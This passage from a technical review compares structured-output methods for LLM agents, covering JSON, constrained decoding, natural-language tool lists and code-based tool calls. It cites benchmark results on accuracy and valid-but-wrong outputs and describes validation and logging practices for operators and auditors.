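| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 58.6% | 76.0% |

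Averaged over the models, accuracy on GSM8K was 78% with a single draft and 73% with a majority vote over 13 constrained answers.

Reddy and colleagues conclude, contrary to Lee and colleagues, that constrained decoding causes most of the accuracy loss from formatting. In their test on MATH-500, asking for JSON lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, and adding constrained decoding lowered it by another 9 to 28. *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) agrees with Lee and colleagues and attributes the loss to the prompt.

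The way Reddy and colleagues scored the answers may explain part of the disagreement. When Qwen2.5 14B was asked for JSON without constrained decoding, 70.8% of its answers were correct, but only 47.0% of its replies were both correct and valid. Constrained decoding prevents invalid syntax, so it should have raised the second figure substantially, but the score was only 47.6%. The other five models show the same pattern. Either constrained decoding lost about as many correct answers as it gained by fixing syntax, or the scoring program failed to recognise some correct answers inside the JSON, as happened at first to Lee and colleagues. Both explanations favour reasoning before formatting, so an operator can use the draft method without knowing which is right.

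### The price of a second phase

The number of extra tokens depends mostly on how much text the second phase repeats. Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 167 tokens per GSM8K problem in free form, 182 with JSON throughout and 187 with their trigger method. The trigger method's JSON record therefore took about 20 tokens. *Constrained Decoding* measured fewer than 15 extra tokens for the same method.

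The next table applies these figures to a hypothetical step with a 150-token question and 100 tokens of format instructions. The assumptions are that the model writes 50 tokens per second, each call adds half a second and reading the input takes no time. The 1,000 thinking tokens are also an assumption, and real amounts vary widely.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
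| JSON throughout, reasoning field first | 1 | 250 | 182 | 4.1 s |
| Free reasoning, trigger at the end | 1 | 150 | 187 | 4.2 s |
| Two calls, record holds only the answer | 2 | 567 | 187 | 4.7 s |
| Two calls, record repeats the reasoning | 2 | 567 | 349 | 8.0 s |
| 1,000 tokens of thinking, then JSON | 1 | 250 | 1,182 | 24.1 s |

The second call has a larger input because it has to read the question, the format instructions and the 167-token draft. Over a run with 20 such steps, using two calls per step takes about 12 seconds longer than using JSON throughout if the record holds only the answer, and about 77 seconds longer if it repeats the reasoning. Lee and colleagues estimate that two calls roughly double token use, which is consistent with their schema having a reasoning field.

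A smaller model can do the formatting. Reddy and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to write drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model to convert them to JSON. This pair reached about 91% on GSM8K, nearly the same as when the larger model did both. A developer can also use the second phase only for steps that need reasoning, since looking up an order number, for example, gains little from it.

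### How the formatting step can change the content

A second pass is supposed to copy the answer into a new format, but it can change or omit the answer. Nguyen and colleagues give two examples from GSM8K. In one, the model's text ended with "The final answer is $52,500", but the record contained "52". In the other, the answer was 0 in the text and 30 in the record. Both answers were already wrong in the text, and the records didn't match them.

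Formatting can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In Last Letter, an answer with hyphens between the letters was wrong, but the second model sometimes removed them. Formatters can differ greatly even when they receive the same reasoning. With SmolLM3-3B on this task, the trigger method's record was correct and the second model's wrong for 11.8% of questions, while the reverse was true for 0.7%.

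The results from Lee and colleagues suggest that the second call sometimes changes answers instead of only reformatting them. On GPQA, two calls scored 7 points above free form for qwen3-8b and 8 points above it for olmo3.1-32b. Reformatting alone should not raise the score, unless the scoring program had missed correct answers in the free text. The second call includes the question again, so the model could have reworked some of the problems.

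The second call can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Lee and colleagues gave qwen3-8b a LaTeX grammar without examples, its ZebraLogic accuracy was 36 points lower with two calls than with free-form output. With examples and no grammar, two calls raised accuracy by 4.5 points. A developer should therefore test the conversion separately, using drafts whose correct records are known.

### What an auditor gains and loses

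Separating the phases gives an auditor a record that software can read reliably. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of the trigger method on reasoning tasks, every record had a valid form. However, the record only summarizes reasoning that took place elsewhere. If the returns agent's draft says "refuse, but the customer reports damage, so a colleague should check", a schema that permits only "accept", "refuse" or null loses the warning. A "reasoning" field written in the second call does not solve this, because it comes after the decision.

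A record can also be correct when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their method with an example in which five dancers swap partners and Llama 3 8B has to name Bob's partner at the end. The model wrote that Bob was with Lola after the second swap, but he was with Sam. A later swap made the mistake irrelevant, and the final record contained the correct option. An auditor who saw only the record would not know about the mistake.

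The operator therefore has to keep the free text and link it to the record, even though the text may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. A program could then compare the last answer stated in the text with the answer field, which would catch both GSM8K errors, and a person could read the text when the two differ. The comparison is easy with two calls or a trigger because the operator receives all the text. With extended thinking, the operator cannot make it if the provider withholds the raw reasoning, as Anthropic does.

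## Tool calls and self-review in required formats

An agent writes a machine-readable action at nearly every step, so even a small loss of accuracy from the format could matter over a whole run. For example, if a format lowers the accuracy of each step from 99% to 97%, the share of 20-step runs without an error falls from 82% (0.99²⁰) to 54% (0.97²⁰), assuming errors are independent and the agent never corrects them.

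An operator can't determine from tests on mathematics problems how much a required format reduces an agent's performance at each step. A tool call is usually much shorter than a solution to a hard problem, it may have several correct parts, and sometimes the right decision is not to call a tool.

### Choosing tools with YES and NO

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaces JSON tool calls with a list in ordinary language. A selector model reads the user's message and a description of each tool. It writes its reasoning, lists every tool followed by YES or NO, and ends with "Assessment finished." A simple text search finds the tools marked YES, the software runs them, and a second model writes the reply to the user. The list is still structured output, since the search works only if the model follows the required format, but it has no brackets, quotation marks or escape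 characters.

The researchers tested ten models on messages to two invented chatbots. One handled customer service for a music venue and had seven tools, while the other offered mental health support and had eight. Each chatbot received 16 messages, and 14 of the 32 required more than one tool. A model scored only if it picked exactly the right set of tools, but none of the tools took arguments.

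Average accuracy was 69.1% with the providers' own JSON tool calls and 87.5% with the list. The five open-weight models gained an average of 26.1 points with the list, and the five closed models gained 10.6. The list also used fewer tokens per trial, 905 compared with 1,319. Part of that difference comes from the test's design, because the JSON condition described every tool twice, once in the prompt and once in the definitions sent through the interface.

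A developer who adopts this method in an existing agent changes the format and also makes choosing tools a separate step from writing the reply. Johnson and colleagues credit both changes for the improvement, but their experiment did not vary the second, because the JSON prompt also asked only for thoughts and tool calls, not for a reply to the customer. The 18.4-point gain is therefore little evidence about the value of a separate step.

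Other differences between the prompts may explain some of the gain. The list prompt required a decision on every tool, while the JSON prompt let the model skip tools without comment. The JSON prompt also limited function calls to topics that were "clearly mentioned", a stricter standard than the list prompt's, which covered any topic that had come up or was relevant. A model that followed the stricter wording would probably miss more second and third tools, and the JSON condition did fail more often on messages that required several. A better comparison would give both conditions the same instructions and use a JSON object with a true-or-false field for every tool.

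### A replication with mixed results

In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) repeated the experiment with their own software and 14 models. Average accuracy was 47.4% with JSON and 62.3% with the list, which they present as confirming the original result. The averages look similar to those in the original experiment, but the results for individual models often differ. The table covers the seven models in both experiments.

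| Model | Original: JSON | Original: list | Replication: JSON | Replication: list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 72% | 82% | 59.4% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% | 18.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 95% | 82.1% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 87% | 79.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 95% | 69.7% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% | 67.8% | 67.2% |

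The median gain for these models fell from 12 points to 5.5. Kimi K2 had the largest gain in the original experiment and none in the replication. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from a gain of 12 points to a loss of 34, although the replication has only partial data for it. Claude Sonnet 4's score of 18.8% with JSON is so far below the original 85% that it probably reflects a problem in the connection between the software and the model. Somma and colleagues suggest that how a developer connects to a model may affect its tool calls.

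The paper also emphasizes reliability, since the JSON condition produced 755 errors and the list condition only 51. Two models, Mistral 7B and a Qwen3 vision model, account for 627 of the JSON errors. Mistral 7B has no built-in tool calling, and its 320 errors result from that missing feature rather than from JSON leading the model to choose badly. The remaining twelve models made 128 errors with JSON and 51 with the list.

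The treatment of errors also affects the accuracy figures. Somma and colleagues scored a condition as zero when at least 70 of its 80 trials failed. Without this rule, the average for JSON would have been 51.9%. The rule is sensible, because a model that fails 76 trials and answers the other four correctly is not 100% accurate, but it means that the list's measured advantage comes partly from the total failures of two models.

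The list clearly helps models with weak or missing support for tool calls. The results of the two experiments differ too much to predict whether it would also help models whose providers trained them to make tool calls.

### Calls written as code

A model that can program could write its tool calls as a script instead of as JSON. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats on 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They used 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which the model must choose the right functions and fill in their arguments.

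In the JSON condition, the model wrote one JSON object per tool call. In the code condition, the prompt contained a Python function for each tool, and the model wrote a script that called them. For example, the script for a task about a circle with radius 7 would contain `circumference(radius=7)`. The harness ran the script, and the scoring program compared the printed function names and arguments with the correct ones.

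| Model | JSON calls | Calls in code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |

Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON, and their average gain was about 4 points. Most of the individual gains are within the margin of error, which is 4 to 5 points for each score. The other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 20 to 27 points, which made the average over all models slightly lower with code (77.0%) than with JSON (78.6%).

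All three models failed because they wrote a backslash followed by the letter n where a script needed a line break, so any script longer than one line stopped with a syntax error. The prompt had told them to use real line breaks. The script was an argument in a call to a tool named `execute`, so the models may have confused the rules for text inside a tool call with the rules for Python. That would be a version of the escaping problem Anthropic describes for code inside JSON.

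Patel and colleagues interpret the results as a divide between older and newer generations. GPT-5.4-mini does not fit this interpretation well, because its version dates from March 2026, later than the August 2025 versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano that wrote valid scripts. A developer therefore has to test the specific model. The failure is easy to notice, since a script with a syntax error produces an error message.

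### Long chains and many parallel calls

In a chain of tool calls, one call needs the result of another. With JSON, the model needs another turn for each call in the chain, whereas a script can contain the whole chain. Patel and colleagues report that code was 18.8 points more accurate on chains of 12 or more calls but had no such advantage on short chains.

The evidence for this figure is thin. The paper gives no table of accuracy by chain length, and only 10 of its 52 chain tasks have 13 or more calls. Across all chain tasks, code helped six models, hurt seven and made no difference to one. Average accuracy was about 88% with JSON and 85% with code. Excluding GPT-4.1, which fell from 98.1% with JSON to 40.4% with code because of its line breaks, code led by less than 2 points.

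The chains also differ from those in a working agent because the test functions only returned their arguments. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. The script could not get the circumference from the first function, so the model added a line of Python to calculate it. The returns agent could not calculate a delivery date that exists only in the shop's database. Its script could pass a date from one real function to another, but the model would have to decide in advance what to do with each possible result. If the order record contained an unexpected note about damage, a script written before the lookup would probably ignore it.

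Thirteen models completed the chain tasks faster with code, typically in about half the time, but GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long because it reasoned at length before writing the script.

For parallel calls, which don't depend on one another, the researchers used tasks with 7 to 48 calls. Ten models made every required call in both formats. GPT-5 improved from 71.9% with JSON to 96.9% with code, and its JSON accuracy declined on tasks with more than 13 calls. To find a limit for Claude Sonnet 5, the researchers increased the number further:

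| Parallel calls required | Claude Sonnet 5, JSON | Claude Sonnet 5, code |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | not given |
| 72 | 75% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% |

The score is the share of tasks in which the model made all the required calls. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 100% with 100 JSON calls, so this is a limit of a particular model, not of JSON. An agent looking up 100 orders can avoid the problem with a loop in code, or the harness can divide the orders into smaller batches. Code also uses fewer tokens above about 26 calls, because a loop stays the same length while each extra JSON call adds an object. With fewer calls, JSON uses fewer tokens because the code prompt is longer.

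Patel and colleagues also added irrelevant functions to the prompt until it contained 128 functions. JSON accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points, and accuracy with code rose by 5.5, which they describe as robustness. But JSON remained more accurate. Averaging their results gives 84% for JSON and 73% for code before the addition, and 81% and 78% after it.

Code is therefore a reasonable choice for large batches of calls if the model reliably writes valid scripts. It is still unclear whether JSON becomes less accurate as runs get longer, because the comparisons of YES/NO lists with JSON covered only one decision at a time, and the chain tasks did not include real results that could change the agent's plan.

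### Declining to call a tool

When no available tool fits a request, an agent that calls one anyway may change or send something nobody asked for. *The Format Tax* found that requesting a format lowers accuracy and that constrained decoding lowers it only a little further, but the paper warned against applying this result to function calls. Unlike an answer schema, which mostly restricts how the model writes its answer, a list of permitted tool names restricts which decisions the model can make.

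In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026), who is not the first author of *The Format Tax*, tested the effect on declining to call a tool. The experiment used 200 requests, each in two versions with different lists of ten tools. One list contained the right tool and the other did not, so the correct answer with the second list was "None". Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters received the requests in English and Korean.

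Each model answered the same prompt under three conditions. It could write freely for up to 256 tokens, write freely but only until the end of the first line, or write one line that constrained decoding restricted to the ten tool names and "None". The one-line condition separates two effects that a simpler experiment would combine:

A_mask − A_free = (A_line − A_free) + (A_mask − A_line)

The first difference is the effect of stopping the model after one line, and the second is the effect of restricting what it can write on that line.

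| Model and language | Correct declines: free | Correct declines: one line | Correct declines: constrained | Right tool: free | Right tool: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 41.0% |
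| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | 6.0% | 68.7% |

For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit lowered the share of correct declines by 20 points and the restriction raised it by 19.5, so comparing only the free and constrained conditions would show almost no change.

With constrained decoding, every model chose the right tool more often than with free output, but in five of the six combinations models were less likely to decline when no tool fitted. The two smaller models named a tool more often, whether or not one fitted. The 4B model's large gain in choosing tools came instead from the constraint making it name exactly one. When it wrote freely, it often named several, which the scoring program counted as wrong.

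The constraint also turned 698 wrong answers from the one-line condition into correct declines. Lee checked all 698 and found no case where the earlier answer had named a tool and then said "None". The scoring program would have marked such an answer wrong even if the model meant to decline, because it required "None" to come before any tool name. In 545 cases the earlier output contained no readable answer, and in the other 153 it contained a readable but wrong one.

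The constraint thus mostly replaced unreadable text with a valid choice. That is useful, but it is poor evidence that the models became better at judging when to decline. The constraint also turned many correct declines into errors. The accuracy figures imply about 1,180 such cases, compared with the 698 repairs.

These models are very small, and the test presented the requests as raw text to continue, not in the chat format that Qwen3 models normally use. In chat format, fewer than 2% of their unconstrained outputs were unreadable, compared with 9% to 65% in raw text. The constraint would therefore have much less to repair in a deployed agent. The experiment does not establish whether the agent would also lose fewer correct declines.

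A required format can prevent a model from calling tools or from declining to call one. According to Lee's summary, *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) found that applying a JSON schema to the whole reply stopped every open-weight model tested from calling tools. The models start a tool call with an angle bracket, which the schema did not permit anywhere a call could begin. A developer who wants a structured final answer from such a model should therefore apply the schema only after the agent has finished calling tools. A list of permitted tools also needs an explicit option for calling none, which a forced function call doesn't offer.

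### Self-review under a fixed schema

Agents may also review a failed attempt before trying again. In Reflexion, the model writes a critique of its attempt, and the software adds the critique to the prompt for the next one. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) tested whether a required format would make these critiques more useful. The test used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs.

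In one condition, the model wrote its critique in free form. In the other, constrained decoding enforced a schema with two fields, an error type followed by a rule for the next attempt. The model chose from five error types: looking in the wrong passage, missing the link between two facts, inventing a fact, drawing a wrong conclusion, or giving the right answer in the wrong form.

Every structured critique satisfied the schema, but accuracy after all attempts was 38%, compared with 50% for free-form critiques. The structured version missed 23 questions that the free-form version answered correctly, and correctly answered 11 that the free-form version missed. The difference is borderline significant. The usual formula for McNemar's test gives (23 − 11)²/34, or 4.2, just above the significance threshold of 3.84. Zhou used a more cautious version that gives 3.56 (p = 0.059), just below it.

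The choice of questions makes the 12-point difference hard to generalize. Free-form Reflexion had solved 55 of the 100 questions after failing at first and had never solved the other 45, so the free-form score of 50% largely reflects this mixture.

In 96 of 100 first critiques, the model wrote that the answer was right but in the wrong form. For 58 questions, it repeated this diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Zhou argues that satisfying the schema used up capacity needed to find deeper errors, but the experiment did not measure this.

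Strict scoring explains part of the pattern, because the diagnosis was sometimes correct. One question asked over how many centuries a set of dwellings was built. The model answered "Three", which the scoring program rejected because the answer key had "three centuries". The free-form critique correctly described the problem as one of wording only, yet the model gave the same answer again. The structured critique included an instruction to write "Three centuries", and the next attempt succeeded. When only the form of an answer is wrong, a short instruction that the model can copy may work better than a thoughtful paragraph.

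Another case shows why an operator shouldn't assume that a critique in a valid format is correct. The question was which band had more members, Lawson or American Music Club, and the right answer was Lawson. In its final structured critique, the model identified a problem with finding information and wrote that American Music Club probably had more members. It then reconsidered the evidence and correctly answered "Lawson", but the mistaken critique remains in the run's record.

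The schema's field order may have made things worse. The model had to choose an error type before describing the error in its critique, much like a schema that puts the answer before the reasoning. Zhou did not test letting the model write a free critique first and add the category afterwards. The experiment also does not show whether a larger model would use the categories better. Until someone tests these possibilities, operators have little reason to replace free-form self-review with a fixed list of errors, at least for models of this size.

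### Logging an action in any format

For actions, the operator can choose a format mainly on accuracy and cost, because the harness can log the calls itself in all three:

| Action format | What the harness can log | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| JSON call | tool name and arguments | tools the model considered but rejected |
| YES/NO list | a decision on every tool | arguments, which the tested version lacks |
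| Code | each function call and its arguments, if the functions log themselves | calculations between the calls |

Code needs the most careful logging, because a single span may hide 48 lookups if the harness records only the call to `execute`. Patel and colleagues avoided this because each function in their test logged its own name and arguments, and a developer can wrap real functions to do the same. Keeping the script also helps. In the circle example, the call log shows a square with a side of 43.98, but only the script shows where that number came from.

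A log of tool calls can reveal problems that checking the answer would miss. When Patel and colleagues asked models which countries in a list had the largest populations, the models often answered correctly from memory without looking up the figures. A program that checked only the answer would have accepted it, but the log would show no lookups.

A decision not to call a tool is harder to log than a call because no tool runs. With the YES/NO list or an explicit "None", the decision appears in the output. With ordinary JSON calls, the harness has to record which tools were available and that the model called none of them. Otherwise, an operator reading the trace later can't tell whether the agent chose not to act or had no tools at that step.

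Self-review lacks this advantage. The harness can record that a critique took place and whether the next attempt succeeded, but the diagnosis exists only in the model's text. The critique's format therefore matters more than a tool call's. If the harness stores the critique as free-form text, a later step can assign it a category.

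## Outputs that are valid but wrong

Constrained decoding prevents nearly all malformed outputs, so the parser rejects almost nothing, and wrong answers can reach the next program unnoticed.

The valid-but-wrong rate measures how often this happens. If V is the share of outputs that satisfy the schema and C is the share that are both valid and correct, the rate is

W = V − C

Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 outputs are valid, and 80 of those are correct. The parser catches the 10 malformed outputs but misses the 10 that are valid but wrong, so W, the share of all outputs that are valid but wrong, is 10%. If the developer then enforces the schema and four of the malformed outputs become correct, the number of correct outputs rises to 84. But the other six are now valid but wrong, so W rises to 16% and the parser no longer catches any failures.

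### Small models with an enforced schema

Ray measured this rate in Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion, all small enough to run on a user's own device. Each model answered 1,000 computer-generated questions, including two-step arithmetic, true-or-false logic and keeping track of who holds a key. The prompt asked for JSON in one condition, while constrained decoding enforced a schema with only an answer field in the other.

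| Share of all outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, even if malformed | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The 39.4-point rise in valid but wrong outputs in the last row comes mostly from a 38.5-point rise in valid outputs. Only about 1 point comes from a fall in outputs that were both valid and correct. Among valid outputs, the share with a wrong answer rose from about 80% to 89%. Answer accuracy fell by 8.7 points, but many of the lost correct answers were in malformed JSON that a strict parser would have rejected.

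The average shares of usable answers were nearly equal (12.0% and 11.0%), but results differed widely between models. Enforcing the schema lowered the share by 6.1 points for the smaller Qwen model and 12.6 for the larger one. SmolLM2 gained about 16 points, judging by Ray's other figures, because it produced so much malformed JSON without enforcement. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-3B lost 15.3 points, so the loss isn't limited to the very smallest models.

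The key-tracking questions give the clearest evidence of harm. Nearly 99% of the outputs were already valid without enforcement, yet enforcement lowered accuracy from 29.0% to 16.5%. The true-or-false questions mainly show how weak these models are. The logic of these questions reduces to "A or B", so always answering "true" would score about 75% if the generator picked true and false evenly for A and B, but the models scored 33% with the schema.

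The schema also had no field for reasoning. In a smaller test with four models, adding a rationale field raised the share of valid and correct outputs from 26.8% to 36.5%, and letting the model reason before producing the JSON raised it to 40.7%. Even with reasoning first, 59% of outputs were valid but wrong.

### A 30-minute meeting that became three hours

Ray's calendar test resembles an agent's work more closely. Qwen2.5-1.5B received 200 requests to schedule a meeting and had to write a tool call with a date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. Correct calls fell from 91.5% when the prompt asked for JSON to 48.0% when constrained decoding enforced the schema. Every output was valid in both conditions, so the difference came from the values. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 36 to 51 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

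| Result | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 183 | 96 |
| Only the duration wrong | 8 | 102 |
| Only the topic wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Several fields wrong | 2 | 2 |

In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model wrote the correct date, time, attendee and topic, but set the duration to 180 minutes. The schema required a whole number of at least 1, so 180 was valid, and a real calendar would have booked three hours.

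The model only had to copy the duration from the request, which it did correctly at least 190 times out of 200 without enforcement. Such a concentrated failure suggests a problem specific to how this model handles this field under this schema, not a general loss of reasoning ability. Ray doesn't identify the cause. The result shows that enforcement can seriously damage a tool call without producing an error, but the 43.5-point loss is a poor estimate of the loss to expect with another model or schema.

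### Larger models

Two tests of larger models found little or no loss from enforcing a schema. *When JSON Is Not Enough* gave four models 300 restaurant orders each and counted an order as correct only if every item, quantity, change and dietary restriction matched. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) compared function calls with and without an enforced schema.

| Task and model | Valid: not enforced | Valid: enforced | Correct: not enforced | Correct: enforced |
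|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Orders, Qwen3 30B | 100% | 100% | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Orders, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% | 100% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Orders, Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% | 100% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Functions, Qwen3 8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Functions, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Functions, Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

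The two small losses on restaurant orders were not statistically significant. Enforcement also made Llama and Gemma less likely to accept an order they should have refused or questioned, such as one that conflicted with an allergy. These results are evidence against a general rule that enforcing a schema makes tool calls worse. Enforcement may still reduce accuracy on other tasks. In a separate test, Verma found that enforcing JSON lowered the same Llama model's accuracy by 25.3 points.

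Valid but wrong outputs were common with or without enforcement. With enforcement, they made up 19% of GPT-OSS's orders and 98% of Gemma's. For Qwen3 8B's function calls, the share that were valid but wrong rose from 32.5% without enforcement to 42.5% with it, even though the model also made more correct calls.

More recent models also fill valid fields with wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4 matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and only 46.9% of its responses had every value right. The last figure is the most relevant to an agent that acts on a whole object, because it needs every field to be right. These scores may understate what the models can do, since the researchers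 kept reasoning to a minimum and scored strictly, counting "United States" as wrong where the answer key had "American".

### Errors in restating tool results

A model can also introduce errors when it copies data from a tool. Hoang studied this in a commercial AI travel agent in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. The model received a saved list of flights from a real search, with a fixed instruction to present it. This isolated the copying step, because the model didn't have to interpret a customer's request.

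Hoang ran 50 queries in each of four conditions. In three of them, the model rewrote the tool's records as a Markdown table, as a block of JSON or under the provider's enforced schema. On average, it got 87% to 89% of field values right, with no clear difference between the formats. Its errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows. An abbreviated name may do no harm, but a wrong departure time could make a traveller miss a flight. In the fourth condition, software sent the tool's records directly to the user's screen. Every value was correct by construction, because the model never rewrote the data.

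*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), a follow-up on the same company's agent, tested conversations in which the user narrows down a list of flights. In one version, Gemini 2.5 Flash received all the records, filtered them and wrote the table. In the other, it wrote only the filter settings, and ordinary software applied them to the stored records and displayed the rows. Over 339 turns per version, the tables were fully correct 45.7% of the time when the model wrote them and 92.3% of the time when the software produced them.

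The model's filtered table was correct in 83% of runs when the tool returned five flights, but in only 6% when it returned 100. The software version was correct in all 93 runs of this test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate on long tables, but was right only half the time with 198 flights.

Most of the wrong tables contained real flights but the wrong selection of them. In one conversation, the model showed 55 of 74 matching flights. When the user then asked for afternoon departures, it returned 45 flights instead of the correct 11. Errors often carried over like this because the model worked from its own earlier table. It failed on 71.9% of turns that followed a failed turn, compared with 31.4% of turns that followed a correct one.

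The gap of almost 47 points measures filtering as well as copying, since the model had to do the filtering that software did in the other version. The scoring treated any table with the wrong number of rows as a complete failure. Without that rule, the average share of matching fields was 82.7% for the model and 98.2% for the software. Hoang works for the company that runs the agent, and the agent uses the software version. An independent test on other data would therefore be useful, but the results already give operators good reason not to have a model retype long tables.

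### Comparing fields with the request

A schema can't detect a 180-minute meeting that should last 30 minutes, because both numbers are valid. A program can detect it by comparing the tool call with the user's request:

```python
asked = re.search(r"(\d+) minute", request)
if asked and int(asked.group(1)) != call["duration_minutes"]:
    reject(call)
```

This check would have caught all 104 failures under the enforced schema in Ray's calendar test, because every one had a wrong duration. It works only when the value appears in the request in a predictable form, so it would miss a duration written as "half an hour".

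A model can misinterpret a request and still produce valid output. *When JSON Is Not Enough* describes a customer who wants two vegan bowls, only one with avocado. Qwen3 ordered two bowls with avocado, which was valid because both the dish and the quantity were permitted. A second model could compare the order with the request, though it could make the same mistake.

The second model also needs the information that would reveal the error. *Gecko* (2026) uses a language model to check whether a tool call's values are reasonable, but that model receives only the call and the tool's specification, not the user's request. It could reject an hour of 25, but it could not detect that a three-hour meeting was longer than the user had asked for.

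### Checking ranges and permitted values

A range check compares a value with limits that make sense for the task. Ray's schema had a minimum duration but no maximum. A maximum of 120 minutes would have caught the 180-minute meeting, but it would also have flagged a genuine three-hour workshop and missed a 30-minute meeting wrongly booked for 60. Range checks are better for catching implausible values than for confirming correct ones.

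Developers often have to run these checks outside constrained decoding. AWS says its structured outputs don't support minimum and maximum values. Most of Anthropic's software helpers move such limits from the schema to the field's description. The model can read them there, but nothing enforces them during generation. Some helpers then check the finished response against the original schema.

Checking other values requires a lookup. In the restaurant test, the four models accepted 52% of orders for unavailable items under the enforced schema. A program could have caught all of these by looking up each item on the menu, and it could also compare ingredients with the customer's stated allergies. If a check fails, the paper recommends asking the customer for clarification instead of automatically repairing a field that affects safety.

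An operator can't rely on the tool to reject a bad value. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a commercial people-search service that ignored a malformed company-size range, reported success and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no size filter. A program can catch this by checking the range's format before the call or checking that the returned companies are within the requested range.

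*Agent Seer* (2026) generates test scenarios for agents from tool specifications. Among the faulty arguments it produced, the main problem was an inaccurate value in 223 cases, the wrong format in 35 and the wrong type in 31.

### Comparing fields with tool results

The harness can detect copying errors by keeping the tool's original records and comparing them with what the model wrote. For a list of flights, a program would match rows by flight number and date, count them, and compare the remaining fields after converting times and names to a common form. Counting rows would be enough to catch the table with 55 flights instead of 74, but not the 25 tables, out of 943 in Hoang's follow-up, in which the model corrupted a flight identifier among otherwise real rows.

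If the user asked for a filtered list, the software also has to apply the filter to determine which rows should appear. It is then usually simpler for the software to display its own result. The model can still choose the wrong filter, as it did in 22 of the software version's 26 failures, so the filter settings need checking against the request.

Comparing an answer with a tool result also can't reveal what the tool left out. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool that returned 20 documents with the message "Found 20 document(s)" when the database contained 4,772 matches. An agent that reported 20 matches would have passed the comparison. When the researchers added this kind of missing information to tool outputs, unsupported claims about search coverage, totals and estimated values fell by 62 to 92 percentage points.

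### Reporting validity and correctness separately

Ray recommends reporting four figures: the share of valid outputs, the accuracy of the answers, the share of outputs that a program can use correctly, and the valid-but-wrong rate. In the calendar test, an operator who tracked only validity would have seen 100% in both conditions. Ray also advises measuring how well a model does with JSON requested in the prompt, as a baseline, before enforcing a schema.

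During normal operation, the operator doesn't know the right answer to every request, so someone has to check a sample by hand to estimate the valid-but-wrong rate. Even 200 checked outputs give only a rough estimate. With 17 wrong calls out of 200, Ray estimated the rate at 8.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0% to 12.5%. Automatic field checks can cover every output, but the share they correctly reject is a lower bound on the true rate, because a value can pass every check and still be wrong.

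## What to record, and who writes the record

An operator can compare a booking with the user's request, or a flight table with the tool's data, only if someone has kept both. Structured records make such comparisons easy. The model can produce them by filling in required fields, the surrounding software can capture them as events, or a program can extract them later from free text.

Suppose the shop wants to record how many days have passed since a parcel was delivered. The developer could add a "days_since_delivery" field to the returns agent's schema, have a second model extract the number from the agent's reply ("The parcel arrived 32 days ago"), or have the harness store the delivery date that the lookup returned and do the subtraction itself. If the agent miscounts and writes 29, the first two methods will record 29. The harness will still get 32 because it uses the date the lookup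 returned, not what the agent wrote.

| Source of the structure | Cost to the model | Cost to the operator | What it can show |
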